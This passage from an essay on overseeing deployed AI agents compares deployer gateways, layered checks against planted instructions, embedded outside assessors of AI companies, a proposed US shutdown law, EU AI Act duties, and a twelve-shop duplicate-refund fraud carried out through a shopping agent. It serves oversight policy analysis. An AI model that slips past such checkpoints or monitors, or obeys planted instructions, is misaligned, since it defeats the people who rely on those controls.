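The retailer has reason to run the gateway itself because it has the order, the refund limit and the supervisor's phone number. Stallman's objection to services that somebody else runs is a further reason. Rules like those of Kaptein and colleagues also need facts about the retailer's other agents that only the retailer has.

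For refunds, the retailer's incentives are also fairly good, since it loses its own money when it pays the wrong person. They are worse when the harm falls on others. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss to the deployer, *E* the loss to everybody else and *c* the cost of having a person review the action. Assume the reviewer always catches the harm. The review benefits the deployer if

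*p* × *L* > *c*

but benefits society as a whole if

*p* × (*L* + *E*) > *c*

Suppose the retailer's agent emails order histories to customers, and one email in 1,000 would go to a stranger. Each mistake costs the retailer $1,000 and the customers $9,000, and reviewing an email costs $3. Each review saves the retailer only $1 on average, so it has a financial reason to drop the check. The review saves $10 when customers' losses are included, which makes it worth doing. A manager could decide to drop it without malice, by comparing the reviewers' wages with the retailer's losses from last year.

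Open-source software gives the retailer a better way to enforce its rules but doesn't change this calculation. A law could change it by making the retailer pay for customers' losses or by requiring the review.

The developer and the deployer can also check the same action. If each misses 20% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If each checkpoint wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate actions, the two together block almost 4%. The second checkpoint adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A retailer that uses the developer's own model to look for planted instructions may miss the same attacks the developer misses, and the share that gets past both could stay close to 20%.

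### Assessors inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their offices. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, makes the strongest argument for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that some risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

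Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give METR's staff employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies models' behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. The assessors can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details vary, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) show. The table also includes Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz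 quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what fits | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
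| Further limit on publishing | No veto by Anthropic | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| May the assessor say how redactions affected its work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

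METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much these rights matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, not just the categories it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

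Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under its terms it can't publish the results, so its public report couldn't cover a model like the one in the July incident. It will give the unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part.

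Critics compared OpenAI's programme with chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access falls short of this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

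Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, mainly because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and close social ties to the companies it assesses, which METR itself discloses. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, but those terms don't remove the main objection. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and access. A law guaranteeing that access would address the objection better than any promise from Anthropic.

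The announced terms let METR observe Anthropic, run tests and publish reports, but METR doesn't run a checkpoint, because no agent has to wait for its approval before acting. The reports can still change what a company does, since customers and lawmakers read them, but that takes weeks, while the retailer's gateway has to approve or reject a refund while the customer is still in the chat.

An outside assessor could have narrower control, approving changes to the rules but not individual refunds. If 1% of the retailer's 100,000 monthly complaints needed approval, an outside firm that approved refunds would have to review 1,000 a month and read the customers' messages, whereas the rules might change only ten times a year. The gateway could refuse any new version of the rules not signed by both the retailer and the assessor. The retailer would still approve its own refunds but couldn't raise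 the limit to $5,000 on a busy weekend without the assessor's signature. An auditor would need remote attestation to confirm that the retailer hadn't replaced the gateway with one that skips the second signature.

An outside assessor with deep access to an AI company is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor may also lack the right expertise. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned in October that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes. For example, even if METR approved of everything it found at Anthropic, it might know nothing about the retailer's refund tool.

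Several organisations that argue for independent oversight would also profit from it. Apollo campaigns for embedded assessors, works as one and offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Stacklok and Aviatrix sell controls that work alongside other companies' agents, and TinyFish, which objected when OpenAI bought Promptfoo, makes agents itself. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Their arguments may still be right, but a buyer should ask an assessor who pays it, who else it works for and whether a company it assesses might buy it.

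### When a government holds the switch

Only a government can force an unwilling company to stop. A developer might hesitate to switch off a model that earns millions of dollars a day, and a deployer or an assessor cannot make it do so. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argued in a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office that control makes faster progress possible. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said. The Alliance for Secure AI also supports the bill, according to an article on the office's website.

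The government would know much less about the model than its developer. DHS would depend heavily on the company's own reports, and the company would have 15 days to send them, during which an agent could do a lot of damage. The department could investigate and demand documents, but it would need staff who could understand them.

It would also have to act while uncertain. If *p* is the chance that a model will go on to cause serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *C* is the cost of shutting the model down, a shutdown is worthwhile when

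*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a shutdown would cost users $200 million and prevent a $10 billion disaster. Ordering it would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 2%. But if DHS ordered a shutdown every time the chance was 3%, about 97 in 100 shutdowns would prove unnecessary, and companies would soon stop believing its warnings. Slowing the model down for a day would usually be a better first step if it cost only $10 million and gave investigators time to find out more. Under the bill, DHS must consider such graduated measures.

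An unjustified order could last a week or more. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary didn't answer, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. In seven days, the retailer would receive about 23,000 complaints that its agent couldn't handle because of the order.

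TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this continuity problem for businesses. The retailer could prepare by testing its agent with a second developer's model behind the same gateway. It should also keep enough trained staff to handle the most urgent complaints by hand.

Critics worry more about deliberate abuse than about mistakes. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the power, because the Secretary would first have to find that an incident had occurred, then report to Congress and defend the order if the company challenged it in court.

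A less prominent part of the bill supports the worry better. After an incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend an account that the Secretary had identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's terms. The order would have to be proportionate, but the bill would let only the company appeal, not the suspended user. A government might be tempted to use this power against a newspaper or campaign group it disliked. The bill also exempts the companies' non-public reports from freedom of information laws, so outsiders would find it hard to see a pattern in the suspensions. Congress could reduce the risk by letting suspended users appeal and requiring DHS to publish the number of suspensions.

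Congress is also arguing over whether the federal government or the states should set the rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would bar US states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a plan that would let states keep stricter laws, but no bill text has followed, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. If states can go further, a careless federal regulator does less damage, but a developer may have to follow 50 sets of rules.

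### Europe divides the work

The EU's AI Act splits responsibility between the provider of an AI system and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The main duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that decides whether a customer can pay for a sofa in instalments probably would be, because the Act lists checks on people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

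| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Appoint people with the training and authority to do so |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
| If something goes wrong | Correct the system, disable it or withdraw it | Stop using it if it presents a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities |

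These duties start in December 2027 for listed uses such as credit checks and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They depend on who controls the logs. If the retailer self-hosts the credit agent, the duty to keep logs falls mostly on the retailer, but if it rents the agent as an online service, the provider may hold most of them.

The division also disappears when a retailer builds its own credit agent on somebody else's model, because the retailer is then both provider and deployer. The same company designs the stop button, appoints the person who may press it and keeps the record of whether they did. The authorities can demand to see the logs, which the auditor with three unexplained refunds could not do. But they usually learn of a problem from the provider, the deployer or a complaint, and they don't approve individual decisions.

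The European and American approaches could work together. The EU's rules apply to how a system is used, however much its model cost to train, so they would cover a credit agent that runs on a small downloaded model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give DHS direct power over the services behind thousands of agents at once, but it wouldn't give DHS a way to distinguish good credit decisions from bad ones.

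### Twelve shops and one broken table

All these arrangements work best when an agent acts only within its own organisation's systems. Agents increasingly deal with other companies' agents, and in those cases no single operator sees everything that happened.

Suppose a customer's own shopping agent buys the same table from twelve shops, and one arrives with a broken leg. The agent sends a photograph of the damage to all twelve shops and gets a $450 refund from each, or $5,400 in total. Each shop's gateway correctly approves the refund because it is below the shop's $500 limit and matches a real order. Each log is complete, and an auditor who checked only one of them would find nothing wrong.

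The payment company could notice twelve refunds to one card but wouldn't have the photographs. The developer of the customer's model might process the same photograph twelve times, but not if the customer runs a downloaded model at home. An assessor working inside that developer would be studying the model's training, and no government department would have reason to look.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues argue that such problems need shared systems outside the agents. They compare these systems with HTTPS, the protocol that lets websites and browsers communicate securely. Their proposals include binding an agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company, creating IDs that carry information about a particular agent, and setting up shared channels for reporting incidents. If the shopping agent had to present the same ID to all twelve shops, the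 shops could compare their records and find the repeated claim.

The same ID would let the shops follow an honest customer's purchases everywhere. Public logs with randomised hashes would protect the customer's privacy but hide the fraud, because the same photograph would produce a different hash at each shop. The shops would need someone they all trusted to compare the records privately. The twelve shops would need 66 agreements if each pair made its own, but only twelve if they used a shared clearing house. The payment company could run the clearing house, since it already deals with all the shops, but it would then learn about every complaint as well as every payment.

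Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions after someone discovers a problem. A payment company could reverse refunds for a few days after making them, but it would first need other companies' delivery records to work out which eleven of the twelve claims were false.
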